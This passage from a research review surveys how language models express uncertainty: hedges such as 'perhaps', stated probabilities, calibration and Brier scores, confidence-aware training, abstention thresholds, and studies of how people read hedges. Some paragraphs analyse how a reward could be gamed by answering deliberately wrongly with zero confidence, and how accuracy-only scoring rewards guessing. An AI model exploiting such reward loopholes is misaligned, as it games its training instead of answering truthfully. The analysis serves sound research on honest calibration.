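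Yeh and colleagues report improvements of up to 66% in what they call faithfulness and up to 58% in calibration, on questions of the same kind as the practice set. Their "faithfulness", which has little in common with Yona and colleagues' measure, reflects how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was correct, with extra weight when readers agree about how confident it sounds. In one comparison, wrong answers got a surprise score of 2.93 when every judge thought they sounded confident, and 0.49 when they sounded confident on average but the judges disagreed.

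The signal is therefore correctness, so this method, unlike the other three, can add a hedge to a mistake that the model makes every time. But it needs practice questions with known answers, and a curve fitted to one subject may not suit another. It also lowers the confidence of all equally sure-sounding answers by the same amount. If the model states all hundred bridge dates flatly, they all receive about the same hedge, which doesn't help the user find the wrong ones. The method can also use other signals, such as the consistency of repeated answers, which could give the dates different hedges.

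### "Perhaps" on a scale from 0 to 1

All of these designs treat a hedge as a sign of how probable or certain something is. That works well for "probably" but badly for "perhaps", if Incurvati and Schlöder are right. On their account, the essential effect of "Perhaps it opened in 1874" is to keep the claim that it didn't open that year out of the common ground, and a speaker can want that effect at many levels of confidence.

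Suppose a judge gives "perhaps" a decisiveness of 0.4. A model that is 0.9 confident in the date 1874 might still say "Perhaps it opened in 1874", to keep that date under consideration while the user checks the archive. The measure counts the gap of 0.5 as unnecessary hedging. On Incurvati and Schlöder's theory, the hedge is acceptable, because anyone in a position to assert the date flatly may also assert it weakly. By contrast, "Perhaps it opened in 1874, perhaps in 1847" is a natural way to keep two dates open, but Yona and colleagues deliberately excluded uncertainty that a speaker conveys by naming alternatives.

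None of these experiments distinguishes a "perhaps" that keeps a possibility open from one that signals low confidence. Liu and Cohan come closest, because they record the confidence behind each word. If "perhaps" is a weak assertion, it should appear at widely different levels of confidence, but it would also do so if models used it carelessly. The lexicon of Yeh and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. If judges disagree about what probability "perhaps" conveys, the word may convey a vague probability or none at all. Sadi and colleagues put "might" and "I think" in a single category, and the phrases in the risk study don't include "perhaps".

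The question matters in practice for methods that choose hedges by number. If a developer's table pairs "perhaps" with 0.4, the rewriting program will use the word to express a credence of 0.4. According to the theory of weak assertion, "perhaps" doesn't express a credence in ordinary English, so the model's users would see it used in a different sense.

An experiment to test whether models treat "perhaps" as a weak assertion or as a vague way of giving a number would have to look at what happens next in the conversation. Researchers could insert either "Perhaps it opened in 1874" or "I am 40% confident it opened in 1874" as the model's earlier answer, keeping everything else the same. The user would then reply, "Right, so it didn't open in 1874", and ask for a caption for a leaflet. If models treat "perhaps" as a weak assertion, they should object to the user's conclusion more often after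 the first sentence. If they treat it as a vague number, the two sentences should have about the same effect. Even a clear difference would count only against the view that "perhaps" reports a credence, not against the view that it expresses one, because a word that expressed a credence could also keep the denial out of the common ground.

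## Experiments on the probabilities models state

Anyone with the correct answers can check a model's stated probabilities against them, without having to judge how sure the model sounds.

### Three sources for a number

Researchers can start from the probability that the model computes for each fragment of text. In the bridge example, the two fragments of "1874" have probabilities of 0.9 and 2/3, which multiply to 0.6. Multiplying puts long answers at a disadvantage, because every extra fragment lowers the product. One of the methods tested in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities instead, which gives "1874" a score of 0.78.

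Both figures become misleading when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once it has written "so it must have opened in 1874", it is almost certain to repeat 1874 in its answer, even if the reasoning was weak. Damani and colleagues give this as the reason the averaging method produced inflated confidence in their tests.

Another option is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the model gives each answer. The model answered 1874 in six out of ten tries. This works without access to the model's internal probabilities, but it takes ten answers instead of one.

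The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but its answer may not agree with the results of the other two methods. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, treats a model's stated confidence as partly independent of the confidence shown by its fragment probabilities.

Research on asking models to state probabilities goes back only a few years. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans worked on teaching models to express uncertainty in words, and Kadavath and colleagues studied whether models know what they know. In 2023, Tian and colleagues looked for ways to get calibrated scores from models fine-tuned with human feedback. Such fine-tuning can damage calibration. A chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, shows that the probabilities the model gave to the options A to D in multiple-choice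 questions were well calibrated after the first stage of training, when the model had only learned to predict text, and less so after reinforcement learning.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from the rate of being right. Researchers sort $N$ answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by stated confidence, usually ten groups. In each group they take the gap between the share of right answers and the average stated confidence, and then they average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

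$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score, in its version for single answers, is the average squared distance between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $a$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - a_i)^2$$

Lower is better on both. Suppose three models each give the opening dates of a hundred bridges and get sixty right:

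| What the model states | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% every time | 60 of 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% every time | 60 of 100 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% for fifty dates, 30% for the other fifty | 45 of 50, then 15 of 50 | 0 | 0.15 |

Only the third model helps a user decide which dates to check. The second and third models have the same calibration error but different Brier scores.

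The Brier score also rewards a model for stating its true rate. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right is the same whatever the model states, and the second is zero only if $q = p$, so the expected loss is lowest when the model states $p$. If a date has a 60% chance of being right, the expected loss is 0.24 for stating 0.6, 0.33 for stating 0.9 and 0.40 for stating 1. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

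### How good the numbers are

Models have often stated very high confidence in everything. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models stated an average confidence of 94% in their own explanations, regardless of quality. Damani and colleagues got a similar result from Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model trained only to predict text. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, it was right 39.7% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.53. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 93%.

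Newer models do better, at least on some tests. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes the GPT-5 series and Google's Gemini 3 Flash as well calibrated on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The GSM8K result is not very informative, because the test has become easy. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), a model with only four billion parameters got 93% of it right. If that model had said "95%" after every answer, its calibration error would have been about 0.02. Questions about obscure facts, such as the opening dates of minor bridges, are a much harder test, and the evidence on how recent models do on them is less encouraging.

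### Training on the Brier score

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing just as accuracy-only tests do. The method of Damani and colleagues, called RLCR, has the model state a confidence after its answer and subtracts the Brier loss from the usual reward:

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

Training with the Brier loss alone would teach models to give deliberately wrong answers. A model could answer that the bridge opened in the year 3000, state a confidence of 0, and have no loss, while an honest "1874, 60%" has an expected loss of 0.24. Adding the reward for correctness removes this incentive. If the model states the true probability $p$ that its answer is right, the expected reward is $p^2$. That is 0.36 for 1874, 0.09 for 1847 if that date has a 30% chance of being right, and 0 for the year 3000. Damani and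 colleagues prove that, in general, the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability.

The proof depends on the scoring rule being bounded. It fails for the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which has no limit on the loss for a confident mistake. If that score replaces the Brier loss, an honest answer of "1874, 60%" has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. Answering "the year 3000" with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model would earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

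Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on 20,000 of the multi-paragraph questions. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of these, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested the model on the same kind of question and on six other datasets:

| Training | Accuracy, same kind | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
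|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In the middle row, accuracy and calibration error add up to 1 in both cases (63.0% and 0.37, 53.9% and 0.46), and the Brier scores equal the calibration errors. A model that said "100%" every time would get exactly these figures, so after ordinary training the stated probabilities seem to contain no information. On mathematics, where Damani and colleagues trained separate models, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant first trained to imitate another model's written analyses of uncertainty was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects fell sharply.

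RLCR clearly improves on ordinary training, but a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. If such a model gave a probability of 80% for an answer about a bridge, a user who had never tested it on bridges couldn't assume that anywhere near 80% of such answers were right. The experiments also used only one small model. A separate model trained only to predict whether the answers were right did almost as well, with errors of 0.07 and 0.24, but this method requires running two models.

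Damani and colleagues reward a model when its stated confidence matches the truth. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues call this factual calibration, but their metacognitive training mainly rewards faithful calibration. A model that makes the same mistake every time should state a confidence of 1 under faithful calibration, but 0 under the Brier score.

### Answering only above a threshold

A model can also act on its confidence without stating it. Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that tests should tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and should publish the scoring in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

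$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. For the bridge, where $p$ is 0.6:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for "1874" | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(The 2025 paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The formula gives 3, as does the later version in *Nature*.)

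Some school and university entrance exams have used penalties like these for years, but most tests for language models don't. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best. Researchers had penalised wrong answers before, but usually without telling the model. If the threshold is published, a single model can do best at every level of risk by answering more often when the penalty for mistakes is small. If the threshold is secret, a cautious model does best under some scoring rules and a bolder one under others.

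The *Nature* version, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four models released in 2025. They used all 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. The paper reports average scores at penalties of 0 and 1, and subtracting one from the other gives the share of wrong answers. The first three columns below describe the models' answers when the question didn't mention any penalty, and the last two give their scores when a mistake cost one point:

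| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, penalty not mentioned | Score, penalty mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Every model did better when told the penalty, so they can adjust to some extent. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question. A model that had accurate estimates of its chances of being right and followed the rule couldn't score below zero except by bad luck, because it would answer only when its expected score was positive.

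In one simple check, the model answered each question twice, independently, and declined to answer if it judged that the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5 with no penalty mentioned, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% and right ones from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would score the model lower with the check, which is Kalai and colleagues' main complaint about such leaderboards. With the penalty in the question, the check raised every model's score.

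Scores below zero could mean that the models' confidence was too high or that they didn't act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* points to the second explanation. As the penalty for mistakes rose, the models' average stated confidence stayed flat, as it should, since a penalty doesn't make an answer any less likely to be true. Their calibration didn't get noticeably worse either. Yet they failed to decline when declining would have improved their scores. A model may therefore state 60% confidence and still answer as if it were certain.

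Confidence can still help predict when models decline. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o could decline to answer but was given no threshold for doing so. A confidence score computed from its fragment probabilities predicted its choices well. GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer at a score of about 77%, and the likelihood changed gradually on either side. So a model can have a fairly steady threshold of its own, but moving that threshold on request is a different ability.

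### Training a model to move its threshold

The obvious way to teach that ability is to put a random threshold in each training question and reward the model by the rule for that threshold. Wu et al. tried this, but their model made about the same number of mistakes at every threshold. He et al. attribute this failure to a step in the standard training algorithm.

The algorithm has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. It then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose that six of ten answers about the bridge are right and four are wrong:

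| Signal for a right answer / a wrong answer | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 / −1 | 1 / −9 |
| After subtracting the group average | 0.8 / −1.2 | 4 / −6 |
| After also dividing by the standard deviation | 0.82 / −1.22 | 0.82 / −1.22 |

The division makes the two columns identical, so the model learns the same thing whether a mistake loses one point or nine. The size of the penalty can make a difference only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

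They therefore left out the division. Questions with high thresholds then had such large penalties that they dominated training and made it unstable. To fix this, they shrank both the rewards and the penalties at high thresholds, gently at first and more strongly as training went on. Shrinking both by the same factor leaves the best decision unchanged.

With these changes, a small model learned to respond to the threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. Its average accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% the user asks for at the highest threshold.

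Obscure facts were again the weak point. He and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell short of the requested level, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. For their larger model, the shortfall was 0.001 when they pooled all the questions but 0.368 on a version of SimpleQA. The model could answer only 8.3% of those questions correctly, and if it had answered every one regardless of the threshold, the shortfall would have been about 0.375. It avoided many penalties by declining more often than the other models, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable. He and colleagues suggest that mistakes on such questions come from missing knowledge, so on a question like the one about the bridge, the model has little basis for separating dates it has learned from dates it hasn't.

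A stated number and a threshold are more closely related than they look. Suppose the model states a confidence $q$, and each user keeps the answer only if $q$ is at least that user's threshold $t$. Score a kept answer as $a - t$, which is the threshold rule multiplied by $1-t$. Adding up the scores over all possible thresholds gives

$$2\int_0^q (a - t)\,dt = 2aq - q^2 = a - (q-a)^2$$

This is the RLCR reward. (The last step uses $a^2 = a$, which holds because $a$ is 0 or 1.) He et al. prove the same result. Training a model on the Brier score therefore trains it to serve users with every threshold at once.

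The model trained with RLCR stated its confidence as a number, but only in steps of 0.1, so it couldn't distinguish a user who wanted 82% confidence from one who wanted 88%. The threshold-trained model responded to steps of 0.01 on olympiad-style mathematics problems, but it gives no number to a user who doesn't name a threshold, and Kalai and colleagues say that people rarely name one. They also acknowledge, as a limitation, that threshold scoring gives no credit for a warning such as "I would guess 1874".

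### Asking whether a claim can be verified and whether it can be refuted

If a model gives a probability of 0.5 that a bridge opened in 1874, the user can't tell whether the model found nothing about the bridge or found conflicting dates, 1874 in a railway history and 1847 on a plaque.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, separate the two cases by asking two questions. One prompt asks the model whether it can verify the claim, and another asks whether it can refute it. The idea comes from bilateralism, which treats rejecting a claim as something other than failing to assert it. There are four possible outcomes:

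| Can verify "It opened in 1874"? | Can refute it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Accept the claim |
| No | Yes | Reject the claim |
| Yes | Yes | Conflicting evidence |
| No | No | No evidence either way |

In the last two cases, the model gives no verdict. Allen and colleagues tested the method on 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA and 400 from SimpleQA, half of them with a wrong answer. They used six models that are now fairly old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared the results with asking only whether each answer was true. They measured performance with macro F1, which averages how well a judge identifies true claims and false ones, with a maximum of 1. For the three larger models, two-sided questioning raised the score from 0.66 to 0.74 on SimpleQA and from 0.63 to 0.70 on GPQA. The average gain across all six models was about 0.06.

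With this method, the models reached a verdict on only 50% to 59% of the claims and used about twice as many text fragments as with one question. Allen and colleagues say that it also took about twice as long, but by their timings it took 2.6 to 3 times as long.

The gain in accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because the one-question judge had to rule on every claim while the two-sided judge could skip the hard ones. Almost any sensible way of skipping at least 40% of the claims would raise accuracy on the rest. A fairer comparison would let the one-question judge state its confidence and drop the same share of claims. Allen and colleagues object that these confidence scores are often badly calibrated, but dropping the least confident answers only requires scores that rank answers roughly by how likely they are to be correct.

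The better argument for asking two questions is that they distinguish conflict from ignorance, but the results give some reason to doubt that they do so reliably. On SimpleQA, the GPT models both verified and refuted 59.0% of the claims and reported no evidence either way for about 0.1%. The Claude models both verified and refuted 19.6% of the same claims and reported no evidence either way for 30.4%. It is hard to believe that the GPT models had learned conflicting evidence about most of the claims and lacked evidence about almost none. A simpler explanation is that they tend to answer yes whether they are asked to verify a claim or to refute it.

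An example in the paper raises a similar doubt. A model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, so the method recorded a lack of evidence. But the model's reason was that people disagree about who discovered America, which is a conflict, or perhaps an ambiguity in the question.

The method may be more useful for checking other systems' conclusions. Allen and colleagues applied it to a database about the safety of medicines, with 228 stated facts and 712 inferences that a program had drawn from them. The method flagged 92 contradictions, including some involving inferences that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. They used a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement, so the program could keep reasoning about the other medicines.

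A model with documents to read can use them instead of its memory to distinguish false claims from claims that lack evidence either way, and a person can check the result. *LLMpedia* (2026) instructs its fact-checking model to call a claim "refuted" only if a document contains something incompatible with it, and "insufficient" if the documents don't address it. Without that rule, according to the paper, a model tends to treat missing evidence as refutation, which inflates the count of false claims. Such a model would tell the user that the bridge didn't open in 1874 merely because no document mentioned it.

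*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) adds a separate label for conflicting evidence. Under its instructions, different dates for the same event contradict each other. The railway history and the plaque would therefore conflict if both dates are for when carts first crossed the bridge, but not if one is for when trains did.

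## Experiments on how readers take hedges and numbers

Even if the dates a model states with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, users still have to read "60%" or "probably" roughly as the developer meant it, and then check the doubtful dates. Psychologists have studied how people read probability words since at least the 1960s. Experiments with language models' answers are only a few years old, and many of them measure trust or satisfaction rather than whether people make better decisions.

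### From words to percentages

The usual method is to ask people what percentage a word stands for, and the averages look orderly. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several older studies and arrives at values such as these:

| Expression | Average reading |
|---|---|
| "Very likely" | 85% |
| "Quite likely" | 72% |
| "Somewhat likely" | 59% |
| "Possibly" | 38% |
| "Not likely" | 21% |

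*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a similar scale, from a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, to match hedges to a model's confidence. The scale's 35 expressions rise almost linearly from "impossible" to "definite".

Individual readers interpret hedges much less consistently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. In a 1982 study by Beyth-Marom, the middle half of interpretations of "likely" ranged from 55% to 85%. So one user may read "It possibly opened in 1874" as a 20% chance and leave the date out of a leaflet, while another reads it as 80% and prints it.

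*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists five expressions whose readings overlap enough to support standard scales for clinicians and intelligence analysts: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The standard for enough overlap seems fairly generous, since the list includes "possible".

In 1986 Wallsten and colleagues found that people read the same probability word as a higher number when it described a more common event. People seem to combine the word with what they already believe about the event. A user who knows that most bridges in the county date from the 1870s may therefore assign a higher probability to "possibly 1874" than a user who doesn't. A developer's table with a single number for each hedge can't account for this difference.

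### Rely on the answer or look it up

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a game that examined what people do with a hedge, which asking them for percentages doesn't show. Participants saw questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" with answers from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I'm certain its Ngerulmud". The questions were obscure so that people would judge by Marvin's wording rather than their own knowledge. By default, they relied heavily on Marvin's answers.

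Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilinguals a version of this task from *Rel-A.I.* (2024). They recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also knew English. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, with only the beginning of the model's answer ("I think it's..."), and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

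People relied on answers with emphatic wording about 65% of the time on average. They relied even more on answers with no marker of certainty, and less on hedged ones. "It opened in 1874" is therefore at least as persuasive as "It definitely opened in 1874", so leaving out "definitely" doesn't warn the user that the answer is uncertain.

To estimate the danger, Rathi and colleagues multiplied the reliance rate by how often a model's emphatic answers were wrong on a separate multiple-choice test. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figures were:

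| Language | People relied on emphatic answers | Emphatic answers that were wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

The product of the two rates only roughly estimates how often people would rely on a wrong emphatic answer, because the rates come from different questions. Multiplying them also assumes that people are no better than chance at avoiding the wrong answers. Participants never saw a complete answer, so the experiment can't show whether hedges helped them decide correctly.

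### Hedges as courtesy

The same people also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues connect this with earlier research showing that Japanese speakers hedge routinely. If a speaker puts "I think" before nearly everything, listeners learn little from the phrase about any particular claim.

A hedge is weaker evidence of doubt when the speaker also hedges many answers they are sure of. Suppose two speakers are each sure of half their answers and hedge 90% of the rest. The blunt speaker also hedges 10% of the answers they are sure of, while the polite speaker hedges 60% of them. The blunt speaker is then unsure of 90% of the answers they hedge (0.45 / 0.50), compared with only 60% for the polite speaker (0.45 / 0.75).

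Courtesy probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The participants relied more on every kind of marked answer in Japanese, including the emphatic ones, and a habit of polite hedging wouldn't obviously make "definitely" more convincing.

English speakers also hedge to be considerate. Yeomans and colleagues (2020) listed hedging, acknowledging the opposing view and stressing points of agreement among the habits that make a speaker seem receptive, meaning willing to engage with that view. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) tested receptive wording on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. The researchers took replies telling the poster they were in the wrong and had language models make them sound more receptive without changing that verdict. They then showed 200 people the original and rewritten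 replies side by side, for five posts per person.

Rewriting human commenters' replies to be more receptive raised their average quality rating by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale, but rewriting models' replies raised it by only 0.13. Participants also thought the person who had asked would be more likely to listen to the receptive versions.

The rewritten replies were softer but no less definite about who was at fault. Because the rewriting changed several habits at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from hedges, and it didn't measure whether readers took the hedges as doubt. It does show why a hedge is ambiguous. "I think you were in the wrong" may be a firm judgement, put kindly. A user accustomed to a chatbot using "I think" that way may read "I think it opened in 1874" as equally firm and not check the date. This is the reader's side of van Elswyk's strategic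 hedging. A stated probability, such as "I am 60% confident", is much harder to mistake for politeness.

### What a percentage seems to measure

Numbers have an ambiguity of their own. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users and showed them mock answers about a medicine's side effects, some with a confidence of 85% or 30%. The participants understood the percentage in several ways:

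- the probability that the answer was correct,
- the share of the answer that was accurate,
- how closely the answer followed its source.

One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several participants changed their interpretation during the interview. Most still preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact.

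The same researchers did not find that preference in a much larger experiment. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw source icons, a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, or source icons plus a sentence such as "Not many sources list these same instructions". Each confidence signal was high for some participants and low for others.

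On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence signal at 3.77 on average and those with a low-confidence signal at 3.62. Even the low-confidence average was well above the middle of the scale. There was no sign that the gap between the two was larger for percentages than for words. People initially trusted answers with percentages least, significantly less than answers with confidence labels or source icons, though the differences were only about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations.

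Warren and colleagues then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust no longer differed between formats and now depended overwhelmingly on correctness. On average, trust fell further among people who had seen a high-confidence signal than among those who had seen a low-confidence one. The researchers therefore suggest that developers should prefer cautious signals.

These effects are small, but the experiment made it hard for the signals to influence people. Each person saw only one answer, so they couldn't learn whether the chatbot's "85%" was reliable. Wrong answers came with both high and low confidence, so following the signal wouldn't have made anyone's judgement more accurate. The experiment also measured impressions, so nobody had to decide whether to take the drug or look up the dose.

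### Better decisions, or only less trust

Kim and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on hedges in chatbot answers. According to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the main result was that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in the model and their reliance on it. Less reliance is an improvement only if people's doubt increases more for wrong answers than for right ones.

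*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measures two gaps between people and models. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when researchers changed the wording of the model's explanations to reflect its internal confidence. But longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A model that hedges an answer and then explains it at length may therefore weaken the effect of the hedge.

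*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on decisions. The study used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1, acting as the worker, picks one and places it. The person can't see the pieces or the board. In these recordings, the model chose the right piece only 36% of the time. The researchers showed the moves to 210 people in Britain, about 42 for each version of the worker's message, and asked whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction.

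In one version, the message included a hedge on about half of the wrong moves and on none of the right ones. Only someone who already knows the answers can place hedges that way, so this version shows the most one could hope for. In another, hedges appeared wherever the model's stated beliefs about the pieces were spread widely enough. The last column below estimates how often people decided correctly, counting any response except acceptance as correct for a wrong move. It weights the acceptance rates for right and wrong moves by their shares of all moves, 36% and 64%.

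| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% | 68% |

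With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Well-placed hedges helped about as much as seeing the board. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did slightly worse than no hedges, because on these moves that uncertainty was no better than chance at predicting errors. People noticed the doubt in both kinds of hedge, so misplaced hedges misled them. They rated how confident the worker sounded at 59 out of 100 for one kind and 57 for the other, compared with 86 for the unhedged description.

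The 67% calls for caution because 64% of the moves were wrong, so a person who rejected every move would have been right nearly as often. The better evidence is that people accepted 74% of the right moves and only 36% of the wrong ones. Another limitation is that participants were judging recordings, and their choices had no consequences.

The precise description deserves as much attention as the hedges. It reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without reducing acceptance of right ones, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. In the bridge example, the model could add "according to a railway history" or "when trains first crossed it", which the user can check against the question they meant to ask.

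Numbers have to meet the same condition as hedges. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people were more likely to accept a system's recommendation when it came with a high confidence score. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the system. Similarly, knowing that the model is only 60% sure doesn't help a user without access to the county archive find the right date, although they can still decide not to print the model's answer.

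More detailed cues can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual text fragments made people agree with the model more, with no sign that they became better at detecting its errors. A more structured display, which marked what the study calls relations, made people click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

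### How people react to "I don't know"

Nahar and colleagues compared refusals with answers. In February 2026, 599 Americans each read 18 questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. The responses were a mixture of correct answers, made-up answers and, in most versions, two or four refusals. The refusals read "I am unable to answer that question" or nearly that. Some also included a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough information or that the information conflicted.

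People rated the made-up answers as less accurate than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but were still more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. An unexplained refusal scored about 1.2 out of 5. Giving a reason raised this to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but made no reliable difference when there were four. The choice of reason didn't matter, even though missing information and conflicting information call for different next steps.

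Nahar and colleagues found that people rated a system's answers as equally accurate whether it sometimes said "I don't know" or never refused to answer. Eighteen questions may be too few for refusals to increase trust in the other answers, especially since about half of those answers were false. But a developer who tuned a model to please people like these participants would teach it to guess instead of admitting uncertainty.

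The participants hadn't asked the questions themselves and didn't have to act on the answers, so the ratings don't show that refusals would leave them worse off. The study also had no hedged answers, and the larger experiment by Warren and colleagues had hedges and percentages but no refusals. A developer therefore can't learn from either study whether users with a decision to make would do best with "I think it opened in 1874", "60%" or "I don't know".

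### What readers make of "perhaps"

Incurvati and Schlöder's theory predicts that someone who hears "Perhaps it opened in 1874" will treat 1874 as a possibility, but not that they will lean towards it. The closest available figures are the averages for "possibly" (38%) and "possible" (42%), which are hard to interpret.

"Leaning towards 1874" could mean thinking 1874 more likely than not, more likely than any other year, or more likely than before. A reading of 38% doesn't fit the first meaning. But a user who began with no idea of the year might have given 1874 a 1% chance, and for that user 38% is a very large increase.

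An average can also hide two groups of readers. Suppose half of them take "possibly" to mean only that the stated year could be right and, when pressed for a number, say 16%. The other half think the writer favors that year and say 60%. The average is 38%, the same as if everyone had said 38%. Pressing people for a number is also a problem, because those who take the word to mean only that the year is possible have to make one up.

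None of the experiments described here separates the two readings. One that did could begin by telling people that a bridge opened in 1784, 1847 or 1874, and that the surviving records support the three dates equally. Each person would then see one of these remarks from a chatbot, or none:

- "Perhaps it opened in 1874."
- "Perhaps it opened in 1874, though I have no reason to prefer that to the other dates."
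- "I am 45% confident it opened in 1874."

Participants would divide 100 points among the dates by how likely they thought each was. They would then read a colleague's reply, "So it didn't open in 1874", and say whether they would correct it. Finally, they would either choose a date to print or give up part of a small bonus to check the archive.

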